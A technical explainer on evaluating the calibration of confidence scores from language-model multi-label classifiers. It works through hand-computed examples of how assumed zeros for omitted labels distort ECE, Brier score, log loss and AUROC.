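# Confidence scores from language-model classifiers that report probabilities only for the labels they output

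## How a language model's answer becomes a set of confidence scores

Multi-label text classification assigns a text every label that applies to it from a fixed set. News archives use it to assign topics, hospitals to assign diagnosis codes, and moderation teams to identify kinds of harmful content. A text may get several labels or none. In single-label classification, every text gets exactly one label, as when a bank files each customer message under one type of request.

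People who use a classifier's labels usually want a confidence score for each one, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how likely the label is to be right. With good scores, a medical coder can accept the codes with high scores and check the doubtful ones by hand. Older classifiers compute a score for every possible label. A large language model (a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) is a common alternative because it can do the task without training on labelled examples. But it answers with a written list of labels, and it reports probabilities only for the labels on that list.

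In an invented example, a news article describes a dockworkers' strike that is holding up grain exports. The five possible topic labels are trade, labour, agriculture, health and sport, and human annotators marked the first three as applying. A language model reads the article and answers "trade, labour", so those two are its emitted labels. The other three are omitted labels, and omitting agriculture is a mistake. The table compares the model's probabilities with the scores that a conventional classifier might give.

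| Label | Applies, according to the annotators | Classifier with five outputs | Language model that wrote "trade, labour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | yes | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Labour | yes | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Agriculture | yes | 0.41 | (empty) |
| Health | no | 0.03 | (empty) |
| Sport | no | 0.01 | (empty) |

Llama Guard, a model that sorts content into categories of harm, writes answers such as "unsafe, S1, S3", where S1 and S3 are category codes. In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) point out that a model of this kind doesn't directly provide a probability for each category, which makes it hard to set a threshold for removing content.

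### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw number, the logit $z$, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the next step on the longer text. Developers usually see the selected token's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. "Trade", with a probability of 0.80, has a log-probability of −0.22. "Labour", at 0.90, has a log-probability of −0.11, and a token with a probability of 1 would have a log-probability of 0. Logarithms are useful because the probability of a sequence is a product of many factors, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

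A label that the model does not write has no token in the output, so no log-probability is returned for it. The model computes a probability for every token at every step, including "agriculture", but the logprobs setting in OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities only for the output tokens and, according to OpenAI's archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023), for a few of the most likely alternatives at each position.

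The example treats each label as a single token. Real labels often take several, so researchers have to choose which tokens to use for the score. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) uses the first token. The LLaMA model splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive", and once the label has appeared in an earlier example, the probability of "ive" after "subject" is about 0.9998, so including the second token barely changes the label's probability. Using only the first token fails when labels share it, as "very positive" and "very negative" do in an example from Cook and Song's *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026). Praharaj and Kasundra use the last token of Llama Guard's codes, which all start with "S". A more general method is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the label, so three tokens at 0.9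 each give 0.73.

A classifier with one output per label avoids these gaps because it scores every label. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The answer is a row of zeros and ones, one for each label, and a text-reading network such as BERT has a separate output for each position. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each output's logit to a score independently, so a logit of −0.36 for agriculture gives 0.41 whatever the logit for trade. The scores need not add up to 1, and the five in the table add up to 2.26 for an article with three topics. Training compares each output with whether its label applied, so each score is an estimate of the probability that the label applies. The estimate can still be inaccurate, and Henning and colleagues note that BERT-style classifiers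 are often overconfident.

Missing scores are a bigger problem in multi-label tasks than in single-label ones. If only one label can be right and the model gives one label 0.80, the probabilities of the others add up to 0.20, so an evaluator knows that none of them can exceed that. When several labels can be right, a probability of 0.80 for trade doesn't limit the probability of agriculture.

Scoring each label separately is the practical choice, and it requires a number for every label. The alternative is to treat the whole list as a single answer with a single probability, but $m$ labels allow $2^m$ different lists, as Kumar (2026) points out in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*. Five labels allow 32 lists, and 103 labels allow about $10^{31}$. The probabilities become useless at that scale. Henning and colleagues work out the case of a medical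 coding task with 8,930 codes and an unrealistically good classifier that gives 0.99 to the correct decision on every code. Multiplying those probabilities gives the correct full set a probability of about $10^{-39}$. The whole list would also count as wrong if one code in it were wrong.

### What the probability of an emitted label refers to

The 0.80 and 0.90 in the language model's column look much like the classifier's 0.93 and 0.88, but they measure something else. Praharaj and Kasundra write the probability of a label $C$ at step $j$ as

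$$P(t_j = C \mid X, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

where $X$ is the input and $t_1$ to $t_{j-1}$ are the tokens already written. This is the chance of writing the label next, given the text and the list so far. The chance that the label applies is $P(y_C = 1 \mid X)$, where $y_C$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and that expression contains neither a step nor a list.

Adding more numbers to the invented model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that it gave trade 0.80, labour 0.15 and agriculture 0.05 at the first step, and gave labour 0.90 after "trade" and a comma. The table then shows 0.90 for labour, although the first step gave it only 0.15. If the comma was certain, the chance that labour appears in one of the first two places is at least 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.87. If the model had only a 0.60 chance of writing the comma and would otherwise have stopped, that chance could be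 as low as 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.58. The reported score would still be 0.90, because it is the probability of labour once the model has already written "trade" and the comma. None of these numbers is the chance that the annotators would call the article labour news.

Labour gets only 0.15 at the first step because the topics compete for probability. Probabilities at a step add up to one, so two topics cannot both score near 1, even when both plainly apply. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 60% confidence in one label, which has to spread the other 40% over the competing options, whatever its real confidence in them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show the same effect outside classification in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president,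 the most likely first token of a name got only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. A question about the future of the universe, which physics has not settled, got a much higher value because the model had only one hypothesis to offer. Reading these values as confidence would wrongly suggest that the model was surer of its answer to the unsettled question.

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of a single idea. Listing the permitted labels in the prompt should reduce this, though a model may still put some probability on "labor" when the list has "labour".

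Tang and Chen (2026), who work on medical images, note in *OmniMed-Jev* that a model that gives its decision as text reports a probability for the next token, not for the decision. That probability can still be useful, because a label the model wrote with probability 0.95 may well be right more often than one it wrote with probability 0.55. An evaluator can check whether it is.

### Four measures of a confidence score

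Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures need only a score and a verdict for each case. In a multi-label task, each case is a text-label pair, so 200 articles and five labels make 1,000 cases. For pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the score, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not. An empty cell is a pair that has a $y_i$ but no $p_i$.

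Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. Among pairs with a score near 0.8, the label should apply about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ pairs into bins of similar score and averages the gap between the mean score $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$ in each bin $b$, weighted by the number of pairs $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

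If ten pairs have a mean score of 0.8 and six of them carry the label, the gap is 0.2. Putting different labels in the same bin can hide such gaps. Suppose two labels both score 0.7 on the same number of texts, but one applies to 50% of its texts and the other to 90%. Across both labels the average is 70%, which matches the score, so the bin shows no gap even though each label is off by 0.2. Henning and colleagues therefore compute the error for each label separately and then average the results.

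The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A score of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the label applies and 0.64 if it does not.

Log loss uses the logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

Under log loss, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the label applies and 1.61 if it does not. Confident mistakes produce very large losses. If a label applies, a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, a score of 0.0000001 gives 16.1, and a score of exactly 0 gives an infinite loss. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues consider the difference between 4.6 and 16.1 out of proportion, since in practice both scores mean "no".

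AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score $s^+$ than the score $s^-$ of a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score would not change it, so AUROC does not measure calibration.

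A low calibration error is also weak evidence that the scores rank labels well. In RCV1, a large collection of news stories, an average article carries about 3.2 of 103 topic labels, or 3.1%. A scorer that gave every label 0.031 on every article would have a pooled ECE of practically zero and a Brier score of about 0.03, but it would be useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. Tang and Chen decompose the Brier score into reliability (the squared calibration gap) minus resolution (how far the observed frequencies in the bins lie from the overall frequency) plus a term that depends only on the overall frequency. The constant scorer has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals that last term. When few labels apply, a small Brier score is meaningful only if it is lower than this term.

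AUROC can also be misread because researchers use it for two different questions. Praharaj and Kasundra test whether the scores for a label separate texts that have it from texts that do not, and average the result over labels. Cook and Song, like Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, test whether confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose the four scores above are those of four articles for the label "labour", and the classifier assigns the label at 0.5 or more. The labour articles scored 0.9 and 0.4 and the others 0.6 and 0.1, so the AUROC for the presence of the label is 0.75, as before. The classifier correctly assigns the label to the article at 0.9 and correctly withholds it from the article at 0.1, both with confidence 0.9. It is wrong about the articles at 0.4 and 0.6, both with confidence 0.6. Every correct decision has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the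 AUROC for correctness is 1.0.

Brier score and log loss are the same under either reading, since replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $y$ with $1-y$ leaves their formulas unchanged. AUROC can change a great deal, so an AUROC for correctness should not be compared with one for presence. An evaluator can compute the AUROC for correctness from emitted labels alone, because each has a probability and is either right or wrong, but the AUROC for presence requires a score for every text, including those whose answers omit the label.

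### Filling the empty cells

The simplest way to complete the table is to enter 0 for each omitted label. This assumed zero requires only the answer itself, but it comes from the evaluator rather than the model and can shift all four measures. (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues include a similar baseline, which assigns a tiny positive number to omitted labels and almost 1 to emitted ones.) If an interface shows the alternatives at each step, the evaluator can look for the omitted label there and take, for instance, the highest probability it reached at any point in the list. Full-label scoring computes a probability for every label in the set. Cook and Song do this by following the tokens of each permitted label through the model. Kumar asks models that fill in masked words a separate yes-or-no question for each label. Tang and Chen did the same with their text-writing baseline for chest X-rays,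 because its list of findings gave no likelihood for individual findings. An evaluator who sees only the text of the answers can ask the model to state its confidence in each label (verbalised confidence) or repeat the request and record the share of runs in which a label appears (sampled confidence). With ten runs, that share moves in steps of 0.1, and a label that the model would write one time in twenty will get 0 more often than not.

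## What assuming zero does to each score: one label worked by hand

Most labels that a model omits do not apply, so entering 0 for them is usually close to the truth. Doing so can still have a large effect on the evaluation, and it differs between measures. The example below uses invented round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check.

Human annotators marked 50 of 1,000 news articles as labour news. A language model writes "labour" for 40 articles, each time with a probability of 0.95, and 30 of those labels are correct. It leaves the label out for the other 960 articles.

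| | Labour news | Other news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote "labour" (score 0.95) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Model left it out (no score) | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate among omitted labels, $m$, is 20/960, or 0.0208. The share of labour articles that the model missed is much higher, at 20/50, or 40%. If a label is rare, a model can miss a large share of the articles that should have it and still have a tiny $m$.

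### Calibration error

On the emitted cases alone, the mean score is 0.95 and the label applies to 30 of 40 articles, or 75%. The ECE is therefore 0.20, which is poor. Assumed zeros add a second group of 960 articles with a score of 0, and the label applies to 2.08% of them. Weighting each group's gap by its size gives

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{40}{1000}\,\lvert 0.75 - 0.95\rvert + \frac{960}{1000}\,\lvert 0.0208 - 0\rvert = 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.028$$

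The reported error has fallen to about a seventh of its previous value, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about the model's confidence. The model is still overconfident in the labels it outputs, but that overconfidence now has a weight of only 4%.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model emits the label, and let $E$ be the ECE among those cases. Then

$$\text{ECE}_0 = qE + (1-q)\,m$$

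This is a weighted average of $E$ and $m$, so assumed zeros lower the ECE whenever $m$ is smaller than $E$. The second term is the number of misses divided by the number of cases, here 20/1,000.

The formula holds only if the zeros and the emitted scores fall into different bins. If all 1,000 articles were in a single bin, the mean score would be 0.038 and the observed frequency 0.05, so the ECE would be only 0.012, because overconfidence on the 40 articles would partly cancel underconfidence on the other 960. Ten equal-width bins prevent this here, but they would not if the model sometimes output the label with a probability below 0.1, since those scores would share a bin with the zeros.

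The evaluator cannot tell how far 0.028 is from the ECE of the model's own scores without the scores that the model did not report. Suppose that full-label scoring would have given 0.30 to each of the 20 missed articles and 0.01 to each of the other 940. These scores would be very useful, because checking the articles above 0.2 would find every miss. Yet the ECE would be 0.031, slightly higher than with assumed zeros. The missed articles, with a gap of 0.70, and the others, with a gap of 0.01, would together contribute 0.023, and the emitted labels would contribute 0.008 as before.

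### Brier score

Under the Brier score, the penalty is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ for each correct "labour" and $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ for each wrong one. If we assume a probability of zero when the label is omitted, the penalty is 1, the highest possible, for a miss and 0 for a correct omission.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{30(0.0025) + 10(0.9025) + 20(1) + 940(0)}{1000} = 0.0291$$

Predicting the base rate, 0.05, for every example would give a score of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The model's score is 39% lower, a moderate improvement.

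About 69% of the model's total squared error comes from the 20 misses, where the evaluator supplied the score of zero. If the model's own scores had been 0.30 for the misses and 0.01 for the 940 correct omissions, the Brier score would have been 0.019. Replacing those scores with zeros would barely reduce the error on the correct omissions, but would raise the squared error on each miss from 0.49 to 1.

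### Log loss

An assumed zero makes log loss infinite as soon as the label applies to a single omitted case. Software usually avoids this by putting a small positive number, a floor, in place of zero. For a floor $\varepsilon$, the 20 misses add

$$\frac{20}{1000}\,(-\ln \varepsilon)$$

to the mean loss, so the result depends on which floor the software uses. Release 1.1 of *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, used $10^{-15}$ by default. The current version of scikit-learn's *log_loss* uses the machine precision of the number format instead, so the same scores can produce different losses when they are stored in 32 bits rather than 64. Keras, a neural-network library, has a default small constant of $10^{-7}$ for numerical work, according to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.backend.set_epsilon*. PyTorch's *BCELoss* limits the logarithm rather than the probability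 and never lets it fall below −100. Its documentation explains that an infinite loss would also produce infinite gradients, which training cannot use.

| Treatment of a zero | Cost of one miss | Added to the mean by 20 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of $10^{-15}$ (scikit-learn 1.1) | 34.5 | 0.69 |
| 64-bit precision, $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ (scikit-learn, current) | 36.0 | 0.72 |
| 32-bit precision, $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ (scikit-learn, current) | 15.9 | 0.32 |
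| Floor of $10^{-7}$ (Keras constant) | 16.1 | 0.32 |
| Logarithm limited to −100 (PyTorch) | 100 | 2.00 |

The 40 emitted labels, including the ten wrong ones, add only 0.03 to the log loss, so almost all of it is the number of misses multiplied by a constant from a software library. Two groups that evaluate the same answers with different libraries could report losses of 0.35 and 2.03.

Whether the model does better than the base rate also depends on the score used and how zeros are treated. A constant score of 0.05, the base rate, has a log loss of 0.199, which is lower than the model's under every treatment in the table, although the model was clearly better on the Brier score. If zeros were replaced with the machine precision of 16-bit numbers, about 0.001, a miss would have a log loss of only 6.9. The model's overall log loss would then be 0.17, lower than the constant's.

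Scikit-learn's developers have disagreed about whether to change zeros. In a GitHub code review, one of them argued against a floor because a library should not modify someone's predicted probabilities, but acknowledged that the consensus favoured a floor that depends on the number format. The argument against a floor is good when the model predicted the zero, because an infinite loss is then the right score if the label turns out to be correct. When the zero is only assumed, an infinite loss would penalise the model for a prediction it did not make.

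### Ranking

For AUROC, the evaluator compares every labour article with every other article, which makes 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. Let $r$ be recall, the share of labour articles for which the model wrote the label (30/50 = 0.6), and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of other articles for which it did so (10/950 = 0.0105). Let $A$ be the AUROC among emitted cases. The pairs fall into four kinds, depending on whether the model wrote the label for each article.

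| Labour article | Other article | Share of pairs | Pairs in the example | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emitted | emitted | $rf$ | 300 | $A$ |
| emitted | omitted | $r(1-f)$ | 28,200 | 1 |
| omitted | emitted | $(1-r)f$ | 200 | 0 |
| omitted | omitted | $(1-r)(1-f)$ | 18,800 | ½ |

Multiplying the shares by the credits and adding them up gives

$$\text{AUROC} = rfA + r(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)(1-f)$$

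Every emitted label in the example has the same score, so $A$ is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.003 + 0.594 + 0.198 = 0.795.

Very little of that number depends on the model's confidence, as rearranging the formula shows:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r - f) + rf\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first term depends only on which labels the model wrote. It is the average of recall and the share of other articles that the model correctly left unlabelled. The confidence scores affect the AUROC only through $A$, and because $rf$ is 0.006, they can move it only between 0.792 and 0.798. An evaluator could ignore the log-probabilities, score each emitted label 1 and each omitted label 0, and get practically the same AUROC. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, calls the AUROC of such a two-valued predictor potentially misleading because the predictor has only one possible threshold.

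The 18,800 pairs in the last row, 40% of the total, are ties that the evaluator created by entering zero. If the model would have scored most of the missed articles above most of the correct omissions, that ranking is lost. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) mentions two less common ways of handling ties, an optimistic one that gives them full credit and a pessimistic one that gives them none. Here they produce AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.594. The model's real scores would have given a result within those limits, as long as each omitted case scored below the emitted ones. The invented scores of 0.30 and 0.01 would have given 0.993.

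Assuming zero can make a language model look worse than a conventional classifier that ranks cases no better. For example, the classifier might have an AUROC of 0.95 and the language model 0.795. If the language model's hidden scores ranked its omitted cases with an AUROC of 0.9, instead of the 0.5 that ties imply, its overall AUROC would also be 0.95.

AUROC for correctness is lower still, at 0.65, compared with 0.795 for the presence of the label on the same answers. For correctness, an omitted label counts as a decision, made with a confidence of 1, that the label does not apply. The 20 misses therefore have the highest possible confidence, tied with the 940 correct omissions and ranked above the 30 correct uses of the label.

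### Adding labels that never apply

Now extend the label set with 99 topics that apply to none of the 1,000 articles and that the model never writes. There are 100,000 text-label pairs, of which the model emits 40, as before. The new pairs all have an assumed zero and a true value of 0, so they contribute no error. The sum of the weighted gaps stays the same while the number of pairs grows a hundredfold:

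$$\text{ECE} = \frac{40(0.20) + 20}{100{,}000} = 0.00028$$

Averaging the ECEs of the 100 labels gives the same figure. The Brier score also falls a hundredfold, to 0.00029, and so does log loss, apart from a negligible amount added by the floor. The model has not changed, and when it writes "labour" it is still wrong a quarter of the time at a confidence of 0.95. Pooled AUROC rises only from 0.795 to 0.800, because it compares positives with negatives and does not depend on their ratio.

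The same dilution occurs with real label sets even when a classifier scores every label. In *Labels in Extremes*, Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers for tasks with up to millions of possible labels. They report that one classifier, tested on a collection of European legal documents, had a calibration error of 0.05 over all labels, which looks almost perfect, but 9.25 over the five highest-scoring labels for each document. They attribute the gap to most labels being unlikely to apply and recommend measuring calibration on the top few.

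Rare labels can also dominate an average over labels. Henning and colleagues tested a BERT-style classifier on hospital notes with 8,930 possible codes. Its average error was 3.8 percentage points over all codes, 14.4 points on the 144 most frequent codes, and 2.2 points on the nearly 8,000 rare codes. The rare codes kept the overall average low even though Henning and colleagues bin positive and negative predictions separately to limit the influence of easy negatives. They note that the classifier never predicts many of the rarer codes, which gives those codes errors close to zero.

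### When assumed zeros make a model look worse

The effect reverses when a label is common. Suppose 500 of 1,000 articles are labour news, and a model writes "labour" for 300 of them, always correctly, at 0.95. Its ECE on emitted cases is 0.05, and the model is slightly underconfident. It omits the label from the other 700 articles, of which 200 are labour news, so $m$ is 0.286. The zeros add $0.7 \times 0.286 = 0.20$ to the ECE and the emitted cases add $0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.015$, for a total of 0.215.

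This model finds 60% of the labour articles, the same share as the first one, and has no false positives. Yet its ECE is nearly eight times as high (0.215 against 0.028) because the base rate is higher. The zeros add $\pi(1-r)$ to the ECE, which is the share of all cases that are misses, where $\pi$ is the base rate and $r$ is recall. With recall fixed at 0.6, they add 0.4 times the base rate, or 0.02 for the rare label and 0.20 for the common one. Differences in such ECEs across datasets therefore mostly reflect how common the labels are.

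Whether assuming zeros improves or worsens the ECE also depends on the baseline. Compared with the ECE on emitted cases alone, zeros improve the score when $m$ is below that ECE. They therefore improved the first model's score, where $m$ was 0.021 and the ECE on emitted cases was 0.20, but worsened the second's, where $m$ was 0.286 and the ECE on emitted cases was 0.05.

The condition is different when zeros are compared with the scores that the model would have given. If those scores fall into one bin and average $s$, their gap is $\lvert s - m\rvert$, while the gap for zeros is $m$, so zeros understate the error when $s$ is more than twice $m$. Suppose both models would have given their omitted cases an average score of 0.10. The first would have been badly overconfident, because the label applied to only 2% of those cases, and its true ECE would have been 0.084 rather than 0.028. The second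 would have been underconfident, but less so than with zeros, and its true ECE would have been 0.145 rather than 0.215.

Assuming zero does not improve log loss in practice, because a few wrongly omitted labels scored at a very low floor add more loss than the zeros reduce on correct omissions. It also ties the omitted cases, which lowers AUROC if the model's hidden scores would have ranked them better than chance and raises it if they would have ranked them worse than chance. The first is much more likely for a model that can do the task at all.

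### Leaving omitted cases out, or entering the miss rate

An alternative is to evaluate only the labels the model wrote. Every confidence score then comes from the model, and the ECE of 0.20 correctly shows that the model is overconfident in those labels. This ECE is the right measure for someone who only wants to know how far to trust a label on the list.

ECE on the emitted cases does not account for misses, however. A more cautious model that wrote "labour" for just ten articles, all correctly at 0.95, would have an ECE of 0.05 on its emitted cases while missing 40 of the 50 labour articles. Assuming zeros makes those misses count, giving this model an ECE of 0.041 against the first model's 0.028 and a Brier score of 0.040 against 0.029. Assumed zeros also describe fairly well a system that acts on the list and treats every omitted label as a "no", but the evaluator is then measuring the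 quality of those decisions, for which recall and the false-positive rate are easier to interpret.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) documents a related problem in single-label classification, where the usual ECE covers only each example's top prediction. In the paper's experiments with noisy labels, the second and third predictions were right more often. Because the ECE excludes those predictions, it became a worse guide to the model's overall calibration.

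Selecting which scores to report can also create errors that the full set of scores does not have, as Ullah and colleagues show with two texts and two labels. The first label scores 0.7 on both texts, and its true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so its scores are right on average. The second label scores 0.9 on the first text and 0.4 on the second, both exactly right. A classifier that reports only its highest-scoring label reports the second label for the first text and the first label for the second. The score of 0.7 is then reported only for the second text, where the true probability is 0.6. The reported scores are therefore miscalibrated, even though each label was calibrated across both texts. An ECE on emitted labels, whether high or low, cannot stand in for an ECE on all labels.

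ConfidenceBench, a test in which models state their confidence in answers to 200 four-option questions, handles missing answers in a third way. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) count a refusal or an unreadable answer as a randomly chosen option with a confidence of 25%. They keep these cases in the score because excluding them would make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better calibrated than it is. Under their rule, a refusal has an expected Brier score of $0.25(0.75^2) + 0.75(0.25^2) = 0.1875$, the same as a random guess with a stated confidence of 25%.

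The choice matters for a model such as GPT-5 Nano, which failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.133. If that score follows the stated rule, the model averaged about 0.12 on the questions it answered, so excluding the rest would have improved its result. The 25% is still an assumption about the model, because a refusal did not necessarily mean that it was unsure. Most refusals came on questions about the wording of well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

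The evaluator has to estimate how often an omitted label applies, because the format of a multi-label task doesn't fix that rate the way four options with one right answer fix the chance of a lucky guess at one in four. The base rate is a poor substitute because an omission is evidence that the label does not apply. Entering the base rate of 0.05 for the 960 omitted articles would raise the ECE to 0.036, above the 0.028 from zeros. The better value is $m$, which the evaluator should estimate on separate data, because an $m$ taken from the test articles would match their observed frequency by construction. A separate sample with 960 omitted cases would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.005.

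With an accurate $m$ in place of zero, the omitted cases have no calibration gap, and the ECE falls to the 0.008 that the emitted labels contribute. This works for the same reason that a constant scorer has almost no calibration error, and the Brier score shows how little it achieves. For any constant $c$ entered for the omitted cases, their contribution is

$$(1-q)\left[\,m(1-m) + (c-m)^2\,\right]$$

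Moving $c$ from 0 to $m$ removes only the second term, which is $0.96 \times 0.0208^2 = 0.0004$. For the common label, where $m$ was 0.286, the same change would lower the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.144, so the correction is worth making there.

| Scores for the 960 omitted articles | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cases left out) | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.787 | 0.500 |
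| Assumed zero | 0.028 | 0.0291 | 0.17 to 2.03, depending on the floor | 0.795 |
| Miss rate, 0.0208 | 0.008 | 0.0287 | 0.129 | 0.795 |
| Invented model scores, 0.30 and 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.993 |
| For comparison: 0.05 for all 1,000 articles | 0.000 | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 0.500 |

Replacing the zeros with the miss rate helps log loss most. Log loss no longer depends on a software default, and the model's log loss of 0.129 beats the constant's, as its Brier score does. AUROC does not change, because the 960 articles that were tied at 0 are still tied at 0.0208.

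Pooling several labels can make a nonzero fill value seem to improve the ranking within a label. In the example with 100 labels, the evaluator could enter 0.0208 wherever "labour" was omitted and 0 for the 99 topics that never apply. Pooled AUROC would rise from 0.800 to 0.998, because each missed labour article would rank above the 99,000 article-label pairs for those topics. Within the labour label, the missed articles would still have the same score as the other 940 articles where "labour" was omitted.

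## News topics: confidence requested only for predicted labels

Henning and colleagues tested two language models on the labour-news problem using real articles. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assigned topics to 5,000 articles from RCV1, the Reuters collection with 103 topic labels. The full test set has 781,261 articles, but Qwen took about 31 seconds per article on four H100 processors when its prompt included examples, so classifying the whole set would have taken more than nine months. The 5,000 articles average 3.55 topics each, compared with 3.24 in the full set.

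The prompt asks for an article's topics as a list in square brackets. In the zero-shot condition, it contains no labelled examples. In the retrieval condition, it includes up to 30 similar articles from the training set, with their topics. The prompt printed in the paper does not list the 103 topics, so these examples also show the model which labels exist and how to write them. The software discards any label that isn't one of the 103.

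Henning and colleagues obtained confidence in two ways. The first was the probability of the first token of each label the model output. The second was verbalised confidence, for which a follow-up prompt repeated the article, the examples and the model's answer, named one of the labels in that answer and asked for a number between 0 and 1. If the model output three topics, it got three follow-up prompts, and neither method produced a confidence score for the other 100 topics.

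The study's calibration measure requires a confidence score for every label, but the paper does not report which score the omitted labels received. It was most likely zero.

### Three ways to group a label's scores

Henning and colleagues compute calibration error separately for each label. Most labels apply to few texts, so each calculation has few positive predictions, and the result depends heavily on how the evaluator groups the scores into bins.

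Fixed-width binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. For most topics, nearly all scores fall into the lowest bin and the others hold only a few each. Henning and colleagues binned a BERT classifier's scores on the RCV1 development set, which has 2,315 articles for tuning and comparing models. Of the non-empty bins, 73% contained ten predictions or fewer. The median bin contained three, so its observed frequency could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

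Adaptive binning sorts the scores and divides them into bins of equal size. In the labour example, ten bins would hold 100 articles each, so the 40 articles that the model labelled "labour" at 0.95 would share the top bin with 60 articles scored zero. That bin's mean score would be 0.38, and the label would apply to about 31 of its 100 articles if the misses were spread evenly. The gap would be 0.07, although the scores for the 40 labelled articles are off by 0.20. Henning and colleagues found that adaptive binning made rare labels look better calibrated than frequent ones, even though models usually perform worse on rare labels. A rare label's positive predictions typically all fit into one bin out of ten.

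The paper's own scheme, adaptive<sub>ML</sub>, bins positive and negative predictions separately. A prediction is positive if its score is at least 0.5. Each group gets up to five bins of equal size, each with at least five predictions. A label with fewer than ten positive predictions gets one positive bin and one negative bin, and a label that the classifier never predicts gets ten negative bins. On the development set, the share of bins with ten predictions or fewer fell from 73% to 22%, and the median bin grew from 3 predictions to 231. On MIMIC-III, the hospital notes with 8,930 medical codes, that share fell from 40% to 2%.

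The resulting measure averages the gaps over a label's bins and then over labels:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{ML},c} = \frac{1}{M_c}\sum_{b}\lvert \bar y_{cb} - \bar p_{cb}\rvert, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{ML}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\text{ECE}_{\text{ML},c}$$

The first formula gives the error for label $c$, where $M_c$ is its number of bins and $\bar y_{cb}$ and $\bar p_{cb}$ are the observed frequency and mean score in bin $b$. The second averages those errors over all $C$ labels. ECE<sub>ML</sub> weights a label's bins equally, whereas ordinary ECE weights them by size, so five bins of eight emitted labels count as much as five bins of 192 omitted ones.

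### The same label with assumed zeros

With assumed zeros, the mean score in every negative bin is 0, and the gap is simply the share of its articles to which the label applies. Averaged over bins of equal size, those shares come to $m$. If a label has as many positive bins as negative ones, and $E^+$ is the average gap in the positive bins, its error is

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{ML},c} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E^+$$

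For the labour label, $m$ is 0.0208 and $E^+$ is 0.20, so the error is 0.0104 + 0.10 = 0.11.

| Method, with assumed zeros | Error for "labour" |
|---|---|
| Fixed-width bins, weighted by size | 0.028 |
| Adaptive bins | 0.026 |
| Separate bins for positive and negative predictions | 0.110 |
| Emitted labels only, for comparison | 0.200 |

The new scheme largely fixes the dilution problem for labels that the model writes, because the model's overconfidence has a weight of 50% instead of 4%. Henning and colleagues chose equal weights because users want to know how good the scores are both when a label is predicted and when it is not. With assumed zeros, however, the negative half measures how often the model was wrong to omit a label and contains no information about the model's confidence. An evaluator could report that error rate directly.

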